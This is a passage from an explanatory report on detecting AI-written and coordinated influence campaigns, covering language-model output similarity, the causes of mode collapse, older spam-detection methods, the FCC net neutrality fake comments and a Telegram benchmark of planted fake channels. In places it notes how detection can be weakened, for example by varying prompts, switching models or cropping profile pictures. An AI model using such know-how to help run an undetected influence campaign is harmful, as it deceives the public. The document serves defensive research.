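The trend between 2024 and 2026 also favours detection when a campaign uses one model. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open-weight models over those years. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The embedding distance between different models' whole answers fell by 10%, which on its own would suggest that models were converging, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%. Model sizes and designs also changed, so the cause of the trend is unclear.

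### Comments, reviews and essays

Most of these measurements use chatbot answers, which are longer and tidier than social media posts. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied YouTube comments. They used human comments from mid-2018 to mid-2019, so they can be confident that people wrote them. They gave 35 models information about the same videos and matched the lengths of the generated comments to the human ones. Sets of human comments were the most varied in meaning, wording and tone, and sets from a single model were generally the least varied. Changing a single model's sampling settings barely increased the variety of its comments.

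The size of the set made a big difference. In small sets, comments from several models, or from models that had been told which angle to take, were at least as varied as human comments. As the sets grew, variety fell for both humans and models, but faster for models. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports a similar reversal in political tweets, where models used a wider range of words than people did in small samples and a narrower range in large ones.

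An analyst should therefore compare sets of equal size. Two hundred campaign posts will look more repetitive than twenty human posts even if the campaign is no more repetitive than people are. The YouTube comparison probably also overstates how varied human comments are, because Tripto and colleagues removed duplicates and spam from them, and both are common in real threads.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar difference in book reviews. It compared 300 human reviews with 300 that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote about ten books. It measured how closely each new review resembled the most similar earlier one. The model's reviews resembled earlier ones more closely, though asking it to write as particular people narrowed the gap.

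How alike model-written essays seem depends on whether the analyst measures meaning or style. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a tool for measuring variety, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was nearly identical, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. The average distance in style, measured with a separate embedding model, was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. A distance in meaning of 0.825 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.175, which is typical of unrelated texts, so most pairs were probably essays on different topics. Mixing topics hides repetition of meaning within each topic, but a style that is uniform across topics can still be detected.

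All of these studies compared text that researchers knew to be machine-written with text that they took to be human. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for the effect on a live platform, where nobody knows which reviews are AI-written. They used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews and ten dates in 2023 and 2024 when OpenAI cut prices or released models. If people used the cheaper or better models to write fake reviews, unverified reviews should have changed more after those dates than verified ones, which are linked to a confirmed purchase. In the week after those dates, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, but the similarity of the review texts showed no statistically significant change.

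This could mean that AI-written reviews are no more alike than human ones, but dilution explains the result at least as well. Lerman and colleagues averaged similarity over all of a company's verified or unverified reviews in a week. If five reviews in a group of 100 came from one operator, only ten of the group's 4,950 pairs would compare that operator's reviews with each other. Trustpilot, whose filters look for coordinated behaviour, had also already removed the fakes it caught. The result is a good reason not to use the average similarity of a company's reviews as an alarm, but it is weak evidence about how similar the fakes are.

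### When nobody knows the prompt

Similarity scores are highest in experiments that give a model exactly the same prompt repeatedly. A real operator can change the prompt for every post, and the analyst sees only the posts.

Lightly rewording a prompt makes little difference to the answers. Jiang and colleagues wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 prompts and collected answers from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same prompt and 0.781 between answers to the original and to a paraphrase. An operator who only rephrases a request will get much the same posts back. The paraphrases all asked for the same thing as the original, so this finding may not hold when the request itself changes.

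Scientific peer reviews are at the other extreme, since each one responds to a different paper and the reviewers choose their own prompts. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) analyses 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. With so many reviews, the difference is far beyond chance, but it is tiny for any one pair. If the scores follow bell curves, a random pair of AI-generated reviews is more similar than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time. An analyst who wanted to use such a gap would have to know the baseline to within less than 0.02. (The true gap may be somewhat larger, as the comparison group includes reviews that people wrote with AI help.)

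The congestion campaign falls between these extremes. Its posts all push one message, but the operator might ask for a post by a worried parent in one prompt and by an impatient bus passenger in the next. The same-prompt experiments don't measure how much similarity would remain, and the analyst can't rerun the operator's prompts to find out without knowing what they were. A realistic test would need posts generated from varied prompts for a single message, posts by unconnected people who support the same cause, and an analyst who has to tell the two groups apart without seeing any prompts.

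## Why do language models repeat themselves?

Language models tend to return the same few answers where many would do, a problem researchers call mode collapse. Its cause determines whether repetition will still help investigators detect coordinated campaigns in a few years. An operator can quickly fix repetition caused by a setting, but most operators can do little about repetition caused by how developers train their models. A developer could remove that kind for everyone with its next release.

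### Sampling settings

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws one at random. Two common settings, temperature and top-p, change these probabilities. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the setting, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest.

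Suppose that after the words "Time is a", a model gives "river" a probability of 50%, "thief" 30%, "weaver" 15% and "pickpocket" 5%. At temperature 1, about ten of 200 answers would use "pickpocket". Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which raises "river" to 68% and lowers "pickpocket" to under 1%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the most likely words needed to reach 90%. At temperature 1, the first three words reach 95%, so "pickpocket" never appears. The same cut happens at every word, so a rare idea disappears if any word it depends on is removed, unless the model can phrase the idea another way.

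But this can't be the main cause. Jiang and colleagues found repetition at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Much of it remained when they tried to add variety by combining temperature 2 with min-p, a rule that discards tokens far less likely than the top one. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this may only show that min-p adds no variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides stronger evidence. On prompts where every option should have come up equally often, more than 94% of calls returned the same one. In some cases the model's scores made the favourite over a million times as likely as the alternative. Temperature 2 takes the square root of those odds, which still leaves more than 1,000 to one.

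Many operators can't use the temperature setting to control how much a model's outputs vary. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, then repeated them at temperature 0, which should remove nearly all variation. The variation did not change for 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

### Training on human preferences

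Developers first train a base model to continue text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example requests and answers. In the preference training that usually follows, people (or other models) compare answers, the developer turns their choices into a numerical reward, and further training makes high-reward answers more likely. To limit how far the model's probabilities drift from those it had before preference training, the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward, with a weight called β.

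The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves for a finite set of answers:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

No answer's probability falls to zero, so in a narrow sense the penalty prevents collapse. But when β is small, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and one receives a reward higher by 1, it becomes about 7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only restrains. It proposes dividing each reward by the answer's probability, so that common answers receive less.

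None of this explains why models would collapse when many answers are equally good, as with slogans or short posts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the people who rate answers have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour text that feels familiar. If so, the reward contains an extra term:

reward = true quality + α × log(original probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Inside the exponential, the extra term becomes the original probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the original probability that was already there gives

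new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Any positive bias therefore raises the original distribution to a power above 1. When answers tie on quality, the last factor cancels out, and which answers become more likely depends only on their familiarity.

For the congestion posts, imagine three equally good ideas with original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, the power is 3. Cubing gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and rescaling gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The collision probability, the chance that two posts share an idea, rises from 0.38 to 0.64. Among 200 posts that means about 12,800 matching pairs instead of 7,600. (The formula really applies to whole texts, so the example assumes that each idea has only one wording.)

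*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answers that were more probable under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This is good evidence that the bias exists. We can't calculate the power from these estimates, because they use the average log-probability per token while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and because developers choose different values of β.

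### What was there before preference training

Training on a learned preference reward can narrow the range of a model's answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a standard version of this training to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through post-training once. On a benchmark that counts meaningfully different answers, the model's count fell from 5.28 to 2.08 per prompt. The count for a 70-billion-parameter model fell only from 2.95 to 2.31.

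But much of the loss comes earlier. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish every training stage. The table shows what share of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Stage completed | Reasoning version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
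| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Preference training | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 38% | 34% |

In both versions, supervised fine-tuning reduced variety more than preference training did. Karouzos and colleagues suspect the training data is the reason. The reasoning version learned from answers by just two other models, while the chat version had a broader mix. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety, but they were much worse at following instructions and at grade-school mathematics. The range of words and phrases often held steady or grew even as the range of meanings shrank, so a detector that checks only for copied phrases would miss this kind of repetition.

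In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly reveals favourite answers that the base model already had. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. That comparison did not become common, and 48% of the model's time metaphors used a river. Adding an example that matched an existing favourite raised that favourite to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. They also produced the repetition without any training. When asked to complete "time is", the base model gave varied answers, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the request, 87% of its answers used a river.

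*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar account, in which fine-tuning settles on one pattern already present in the base model and preference training then concentrates probability within it. Parikh's results mostly fit this account. When given a short list of the answers that other models favour, base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

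One awkward case is the word "serendipity", which the 105 models gave 46% of the time when asked to "pick a word". The base version of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model never produced it in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer at 14%, and the later stages cut it to 7% and then 2%. So fine-tuning can bring out a favourite that ordinary sampling from the base model does not show, and preference training does not always strengthen it. Fortier and colleagues themselves found that repeating an implausible metaphor five to seven times in the training data was enough to teach it. Their experiments cover five metaphor topics and one small fine-tuned model, which is thin support for a claim about language models in general.

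### Why models from different developers agree

Models from different developers also resemble each other before post-training. With the "Happy to help" opening, base models from three developers most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama most often compared time to a river, while the other two compared it to a thief. The similarities may arise because all three models learned from much the same web pages, but Fortier and colleagues did not examine the training text.

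Word frequency doesn't explain the repetition. Parikh calculates that if models picked answers in proportion to how common the words are in general text, the leading answer in a category would make up 12% of answers on average. It makes up 63%. The models also aren't just reproducing human habits, since "oak" made up 95% of their trees but only 31% of the first answers that American students gave in an earlier survey.

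Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. Karouzos and colleagues document this for Olmo 3, whose training data include answers from OpenAI's GPT models and from the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. There is good evidence that such training can make models alike. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) trained 20 models on one teacher's outputs, and all of them ended up close to the teacher and to each other. However, those 20 models also started from identical parameters, unlike the models of rival companies. It is unknown how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from training on other models' text, because their developers keep the training data secret. Jiang and colleagues offer shared data suppliers and the accidental inclusion of model-written text only as possible explanations.

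Qiu and colleagues found that models differ more in wording than in content. An operator who spreads a campaign over several companies' models may therefore vary its phrasing more than its ideas.

### The operator repeats things too

Some of the similarity in a campaign comes from the operator's prompts rather than from mode collapse. An operator who wants 200 posts in favour of a congestion charge may use one prompt for all of them, and a human writer given the same instructions 200 times would also repeat themselves.

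The earlier example shows how the two causes combine. With one prompt and a collision probability of 0.64, about 12,800 of the 19,900 pairs match. Now let the operator write ten prompts that lead to entirely different ideas, and use each for 20 posts. Only the 1,900 pairs that share a prompt can match, and about 1,200 of them do. An analyst who counts 1,200 matches can't work backwards from that number, because one prompt and a much more varied model, with a collision probability of 0.06, would produce the same count. The defender sees only the sum. (Real prompts about one policy would overlap, so the drop would be smaller.)

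How long the signal lasts depends on how much of the repetition comes from the model and how much from the operator. Better training can reduce the model's share, but it can't remove the operator's as long as the campaign has one message and the operator doesn't vary the instructions.

### Training for variety

Developers have their own reasons to fix mode collapse, since repetitive models are poor at brainstorming and fiction and explore less during reinforcement learning. Several methods now reduce it in experiments. Li and colleagues used a classifier to group a model's answers by meaning, then multiplied each answer's quality reward by a score for how many of the other answers it differed from. The 8-billion-parameter model that had dropped to 2.08 distinct answers under ordinary training reached 5.49 with this method, and its answers also won more quality comparisons. When asked four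 times where to shop for a leather wallet, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered Amazon each time, while the retrained one answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) instead rewards a group of answers for spreading out in embedding space. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and an answer earns a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five if it meets a quality threshold. After training, the model named 40 different shades in 100 answers, up from 18. Both methods train models to reduce almost exactly the similarity that a mutual-similarity detector measures, so cosine scores would probably be the first signal to weaken. Habits that the rewards don't measure, such as the order of a post's points, might last longer.

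It also matters whether variety becomes the default. The model in *Forty Shades of Blue* behaves normally unless the prompt assigns it a role, and *PRISM* (2026) also aims for variety on demand, so an operator would have to know about the feature and switch it on. A model that was varied by default would weaken the signal in every campaign that used it, including those run by careless operators. Fine-tuning on text with the desired spread is another way to change a model's variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that this can raise or lower a model's variety towards the target's, since some models start out more varied than the target.

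The models on sale do not yet show a general shift. In Parikh's census, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers over successive releases. Some of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models moved the other way, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 stayed close to the conventional end. A single release can still greatly change how often a model repeats itself. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 on the same base, but v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. An operator who switched from v3-0324 to v3.2 might get a more varied campaign without trying.

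## How were spam and influence campaigns found before language models?

Spam and influence campaigns repeated themselves long before operators had language models, because anyone who writes to thousands of people, or for thousands of fake accounts, has to reuse material. By 2010, researchers had a working procedure for using this repetition to find campaigns. Software reduces each message to a compact form, finds similar pairs without comparing every pair in full, links them, and groups linked messages into clusters. Someone then has to decide whether each cluster is a campaign, a form letter or a widely shared joke.

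### Comparing messages cheaply

Suppose a spammer sends these two messages:

- Claim your free gift card today before the offer ends
- Claim your free gift voucher today before the offer ends

A word shingle is a run of consecutive words. With runs of three, each message has eight shingles, starting with "claim your free" and "your free gift". The word that changed appears in three of them, so the messages share the other five. Together the two messages have 11 different shingles, so the fraction they share, called the Jaccard similarity, is 5/11, or about 0.45. Davey and colleagues calculated it for runs of characters instead of words.

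Small edits lower this score sharply. "Get your free gift voucher today before the deal ends" differs from the first message by three words, and any reader would recognise the same pitch. But the two messages share only two of their 14 distinct shingles, so their similarity is 0.14.

Long messages have long lists of shingles, and comparing the lists is slow. MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find near-copies of web pages, replaces each list with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle, and the software keeps only the smallest number in each message. The first two messages have 11 different shingles between them, each equally likely to get the smallest number. Both messages keep the same number only when one of the five shared shingles gets it, so the chance of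 a match is 5/11, which is their Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, the two messages would match on about 45 numbers, give or take five.

That still leaves five billion pairs among 100,000 posts. To avoid checking them all, the software can cut each message's 100 numbers into 20 blocks of five, and compare two messages only if they have an identical block. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 passes this test 99.96% of the time, compared with 32% for a pair at 0.45 and about 0.1% for a pair at 0.14.

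This rule would almost never pair the first and third spam messages directly. But the "Claim your free gift voucher" message has a similarity of 0.45 to both of them, so it can connect them. The more versions a spammer sends, the more of these connecting messages there are. Such chains can also merge unrelated messages into one cluster, so investigators usually set a strict threshold for a link.

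### Spam on Facebook

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting and Characterizing Social Spam Campaigns*, ran the whole procedure on messages that people had left on each other's Facebook pages. They started with 187 million messages and kept the 2.08 million that contained a web link. They hashed every run of ten characters in each message, using one hash function instead of many, and kept the 20 smallest values. They linked two messages if at least 19 of the 20 values matched. They also linked messages that led to the same web address, after undoing tricks such as writing "dot" in place of a full stop.

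Grouping similar posts produced 1.4 million clusters, most of them tiny. Gao and colleagues kept only the clusters with posts from at least five accounts and a median gap between posts of at most an hour and a half, which left 297 clusters containing 212,863 posts. They then looked for evidence other than similarity, mainly by checking the links against lists of known malicious sites, and confirmed 93.9% of the posts as malicious.

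The outside checks make this a much stronger result than a high similarity score would be. But the result makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the cutoffs for accounts and timing after seeing how many confirmed posts each combination would give. The clusters were also smaller than the campaigns. For example, posts telling people that someone had a crush on them were spread over 21 clusters, which the researchers joined by hand.

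More than 97% of the accounts that posted the spam were real people's accounts that the spammers had taken over. Even a post correctly identified as part of a campaign was therefore poor evidence against the account's owner.

### When the wording varies

Email spammers were already varying their text heavily. In *Spamming Botnets*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2008) searched 5.4 million messages sampled from Hotmail for spam sent by botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one operator's control. They reduced each email to 20 hashed shingles, which are hashes of short, overlapping runs of text. In about half of the campaigns they identified, no two emails shared ten or more of the 20.

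Their software, AutoRE, found these campaigns through the links instead of the text, since most spam has to direct its reader to a website. Spammers varied the links too, often by adding random letters to the end. AutoRE found the part that stayed the same and wrote a pattern around it, such as a particular path followed by 9 to 27 letters. It kept a pattern only if the matching emails came from at least 20 separately run networks within five days. It also discarded any pattern that a random link had more than a 1 in 2⁹⁰ chance of matching.

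AutoRE found 7,721 campaigns, comprising 580,466 spam emails from 340,050 internet addresses, and wrongly matched at most 0.2% of legitimate email. In most campaigns, the web pages behind the links were at least 75% alike, which is good evidence that the emails belonged together. Individual hijacked computers did not send mail in a distinctive way, but those in the same campaign often acted almost in unison. In half of the campaigns, the standard deviation of the sending times was under two hours.

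The patterns went out of date quickly. Those from November 2006 caught five of the spam emails sampled in July 2007, while those from June 2007 caught about 50,000. Much of the June patterns' success came from matching any domain name, so they still caught emails from a spammer who bought a new domain but kept the same software.

### Recovering the template

Links can't help detect spam that contains none, such as messages promoting a low-priced share. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) tried to recover the template used to generate the text. Botnet operators sent each hijacked computer a template with fixed wording and slots, and the computer filled some slots with phrases from lists and others with random characters. Pitsillidis and colleagues ran captured copies of the spamming software in a sealed environment and collected everything it tried to send.

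Their program looks for strings of at least six characters that appear in every message, in the same order. These are the fixed wording. It then examines what fills the gaps. Suppose the spam about free gifts has a slot that has so far contained "gift card", "voucher" or "phone". Before writing these three phrases into a filter, the program has to judge whether the spammer's list contains a fourth. If the rarest phrase so far fills a share f of m messages, the chance of having missed another phrase at least that common is no more than

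1 / (1 + f)ᵐ

If three phrases each appear in a third of the messages, the chance that the list is missing a phrase falls below 1% after 17 messages, and the program accepts the list as complete. If it can't be confident about a slot, it allows any characters of the right type there.

Pitsillidis and colleagues tested this on templates from Storm, a large botnet. Filters built from 1,000 messages per template caught every later message from the 9,204 templates that included links. For 99% of the 1,472 share-tip templates, they missed no more than 0.22% of later messages. None of the filters matched anything in four collections of legitimate email, which held about a million messages. With only 50 messages per template, the program could not write a safe filter for 57% of the share-tip templates, which were short and consisted almost entirely of slots.

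In tests on four live botnets, filters learned from one infected computer's spam missed 0.07% to 3.56% of the spam from other infected computers when they had to judge each message immediately. Judging messages one at a time by general signs of spam could do far worse. A standard filter trained on other recent spam gave a score of zero to 96% of the messages from another botnet, Waledac.

The captured computers gave the researchers a large sample known to come from one operator, which an analyst of the congestion posts would not have. The researchers could learn the pattern from that sample and then search for it, without first having to find 200 campaign messages among 100,000 organic ones.

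### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging more for faster access to them. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The Pew Research Center (2017) found that only 6% were unique and that seven texts made up 38% of the total. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second.

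Neither fact proves fraud. Advocacy groups routinely give their supporters a letter to sign, and the FCC let organisations upload comments in bulk, so thousands of comments could share one timestamp.

In a post on HackerNoon (2017), the data scientist Jeff Kao described how he found the best-disguised batch, which contained hardly any copies. He removed exact duplicates, which left 2.96 million different texts, and represented each text by the average of its word vectors, which are embeddings of single words. Swapping one word for a near-synonym barely changes this average. He then clustered the texts and found nearly 150 groups. The batch was the largest group in favour of repeal, with 1.3 million comments.

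When Kao lined these up, he saw the same sentences in the same order, assembled from interchangeable phrases. Where one comment had "a light-touch approach", others had "a market-based policy" or "a hands-off framework". Quartz reported that the text had about 20 such slots, and that three options in each would give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible versions. If a program picked 1.3 million of those at random, only about 240 pairs would be identical. The batch made up about 44% of all the different texts in the proceeding, so an analyst who only counted duplicates would have mistaken it for an enormous grassroots response.

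Shingles would also have worked poorly. With three equally likely options per slot, two comments agree on a given slot only a third of the time, so they share few long runs of words. Kao credits the clustering by meaning, which is consistent with this calculation.

Kao had found a template, but that didn't show whether the people named on the comments had agreed to them. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) points out that a comment built from interchangeable phrases isn't necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the phrases and signed their own name. Kao thought fraud was by far the most likely explanation, but said that the email addresses and submission times still needed checking.

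One way to check whether comments were genuine was to ask the people named on them. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) describes a survey by the Startup Policy Lab, which contacted a random sample of 450,000 commenters. Among those who replied, 88% of the people named on comments for repealing net neutrality denied submitting them, compared with 4% of those named on comments for keeping it. The gap is probably too large to be explained by differences between the people who replied and those who didn't.

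The email addresses were even more revealing. BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* (2019) traced a batch of 1.9 million comments to a single uploader, a political consultancy called Media Bridge. One of the reporters told the Center for Public Integrity in an interview that Kao's 1.3 million comments made up much of that batch. Across the whole batch, 94% of the email addresses appeared in one stolen database, compared with at most 50% for any other major uploader. One comment carried the name of a woman who had died more than a year earlier.

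Media Bridge denied fraud and argued that a high match rate was a sign of validity, because most Americans' details appear in breached databases. That might explain an overlap with stolen data in general, but not why one database matched so well, or why BuzzFeed News found names and street addresses copied exactly from it, including an address with underscores in place of spaces.

### What the Attorney General established

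Unlike outside analysts, New York's Attorney General could subpoena the companies involved. In May 2021 her office reported that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake (Arbel, 2021). Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments. The firms it hired were supposed to recruit real commenters with prizes such as gift cards, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

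BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* (2021) reports that an advertising company claimed its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to put their names to comments, but none of them had done so. The company had instead copied about 1.4 million identities from the stolen database and reused about 100,000 from an earlier FCC proceeding. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud. Three other firms, responsible for 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that another three settled that year, including LCX, the advertising company that BuzzFeed News had identified.

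Fake comments were also submitted in support of keeping the net neutrality rules. A single college student apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

Kao's clustering exposed well under a tenth of the fake comments, although he suspected there were millions more. Many of the rest were form letters with identical wording. A form letter reads the same whether the person named at the bottom signed it or a contractor copied the name from a stolen list, so the text could not show which had happened.

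The clusters also affected estimates of what the public wanted. After removing duplicates and clusters, Kao had fewer than 800,000 comments left. He read a random sample of 1,000 and found three that clearly favoured repeal. This is strong evidence of what people who wrote their own comments wanted, but weaker evidence of public opinion, because removing the clusters also removed everyone who had sincerely signed a form letter.

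### Linking accounts by what they do

An operator who runs 50 accounts for months leaves traces besides wording. The accounts may share the same links, repost the same messages within seconds of each other, or use the same hashtags in the same order. The order can be informative because five hashtags can be arranged in 120 ways.

Analysts can use such traces to link accounts in a coordination network. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco et al., 2021) describes a general method. The analyst chooses a type of trace, lists which accounts left which traces, links accounts whose lists are unusually similar, removes the weak links, and examines the groups that remain. The paper applies this method to several Twitter cases, including images posted during the Hong Kong protests, hashtag sequences before the 2018 US midterm elections, and synchronised posts promoting cryptocurrencies.

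Counting the items two accounts have in common would mostly find people who post a lot. Suppose 10,000 equally popular news links circulate in a week. Two people who each post 1,000 of them at random will have about 100 in common. Two campaign accounts that post 20 links each might have 15 in common, when chance would give them 0.04. A raw count would still rank the campaign accounts far below the first pair.

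Cosine similarity corrects for how many links each account posts. When every link has equal weight, it is the number of links the two accounts have in common divided by the square root of the product of their link totals. The news addicts, with 100 links in common, score 100/1,000, or 0.1, and the campaign accounts, with 15 in common, score 15/20, or 0.75.

Popular items also need less weight, because half the platform may share a celebrity's post. A common approach divides the total number of accounts by the number that shared the item, then uses the natural logarithm of the result as the item's weight. Among 10,000 accounts, an item that 5,000 shared gets a weight of 0.7, and an item that three shared gets 8.1.

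*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri et al., 2024) tested coordination networks on influence operations that Twitter had already identified. The data covered 49 million tweets and operations from six countries. Removing weak links, the usual way to clean up such a network, did not reliably pick out the operators' accounts in every campaign. Combining several kinds of trace and keeping the most central accounts in the resulting network worked better. A classifier trained on the combined network had a precision above 95%.

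That figure is impressive, but it comes from campaigns that Twitter caught, and better-hidden ones may leave fewer traces. Precision would also be lower where operations are rarer. The method is little help with the 200 congestion accounts, which have no history of shared links or reposts to compare.

### Faces with their eyes in the same place

Profile pictures could also link accounts. From about 2019, many fake accounts used portraits from generative adversarial networks, an early type of AI image generator. The best-known, StyleGAN, was trained on photographs cropped and rotated so that the eyes were in nearly the same place, so the faces it produced had their eyes there too.

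If an analyst overlays 50 of the AI-generated profile pictures, the eyes line up while the hair and backgrounds blur. Nobody would notice this in one picture, since plenty of real portraits are centred on the face. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and Prevalence of Fake Social Media Profiles with AI-generated Faces*, used eye position and human inspection to assemble a set of 1,420 Twitter accounts with such pictures. They estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active accounts used one.

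Matching eye positions are evidence of which generator was used, but weak evidence of who used it. A free website showed a new StyleGAN face each time someone reloaded the page, so two strangers who wanted to hide their own faces could easily end up with matching eye positions. The alignment is better evidence of a campaign when the accounts also joined in the same week or share the same links. An operator who knew about the alignment could remove it by cropping each picture differently, which takes a few seconds.

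### The cost of variation

Most of these methods assume that an operator won't bother to make every message different. For text, this was usually a safe assumption. Random characters are easy to generate, but Pitsillidis and colleagues point out that a sales pitch has to be roughly grammatical, and that scrambling it would probably lose customers. They did see one easy countermeasure, which was to give each hijacked computer its own version of the template.

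Variation that reads naturally took more work. Kao told Quartz that he could probably write a program to compose and submit the net neutrality comments in about an hour, but somebody still had to think of the phrases and make them fit together. Three options for each of 20 slots is 60 phrases, which produced billions of wordings that all made the same argument in the same order. An operator who wanted 200 posts with different stories and lines of argument had to write all 200 or employ people to do it, as the Russian operation in St. Petersburg did.

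A language model can now write many different versions of a message for almost nothing, but other kinds of variation still cost money. Xie and colleagues expected few spammers to use a different domain for every email, because they would have to register and pay for each one. Similarly, an operator with 200 different posts still needs 200 accounts to post them from.

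## Do campaign detectors work when a model writes every message?

A language model can word every message in a campaign differently, which removes the copied text that many older methods relied on. It is hard to test whether detectors still work, because researchers rarely know for certain which real accounts belong to a campaign. They usually use a list of accounts that a platform has removed instead, but that list contains only the campaigns the platform found. Platforms also restrict data sharing, so few test sets exist. In *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches*, Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues therefore proposed assembling artificial campaigns from pieces of real ones.

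In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a model write whole campaigns and planted them among real Telegram channels, so they knew exactly which channels a detector should find.

### Planting campaigns among real channels

A Telegram channel is a one-way feed to its subscribers. Antonakaki and Ioannidis took 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, a fifth of them about the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They added five, ten or twenty fake channels to this data, without posting anything on Telegram, and checked whether detectors ranked the fake channels above the real ones.

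Each fake channel borrowed the title, description and style of a real one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote ten ordinary posts a day for it in response to that day's headlines, and usually four more that pushed the campaign's claim. All the claims were fictional. Some involved an invented organisation, such as a relief group that diverted aid convoys. Others were vague rumours, such as one that a new humanitarian corridor would open, with no unusual name for a detector to match.

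The 20 campaigns differed in how hard the imaginary operator tried to hide. In the crudest, every channel posted the same text. In others, each channel posted its own paraphrase, or half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, or each channel restated the claim in its borrowed voice. The channels posted either within five minutes of each other or over six hours, and a few campaigns included a shared link. Most ran during two calm weeks in July 2025, but three ran in June during the war between Israel and Iran, when real channels were posting much more. Antonakaki and Ioannidis generated each campaign three times and averaged the results.

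They tested five detectors, each of which looks for a different kind of match between channels:

- Identical text: two channels post the same text within an hour. Forwarded posts don't count, since Telegram labels them.
- Shared links: two channels post the same web address within an hour.
- Timing: two channels post in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity levels predict.
- Wording: two posts within six hours of each other use many of the same words and word pairs.
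- Meaning: two posts within six hours of each other have embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The embedding model covers English and Russian, so it can match a post with its translation.

The detectors that compare posts then turn matches into scores. For each pair of channels, they calculate

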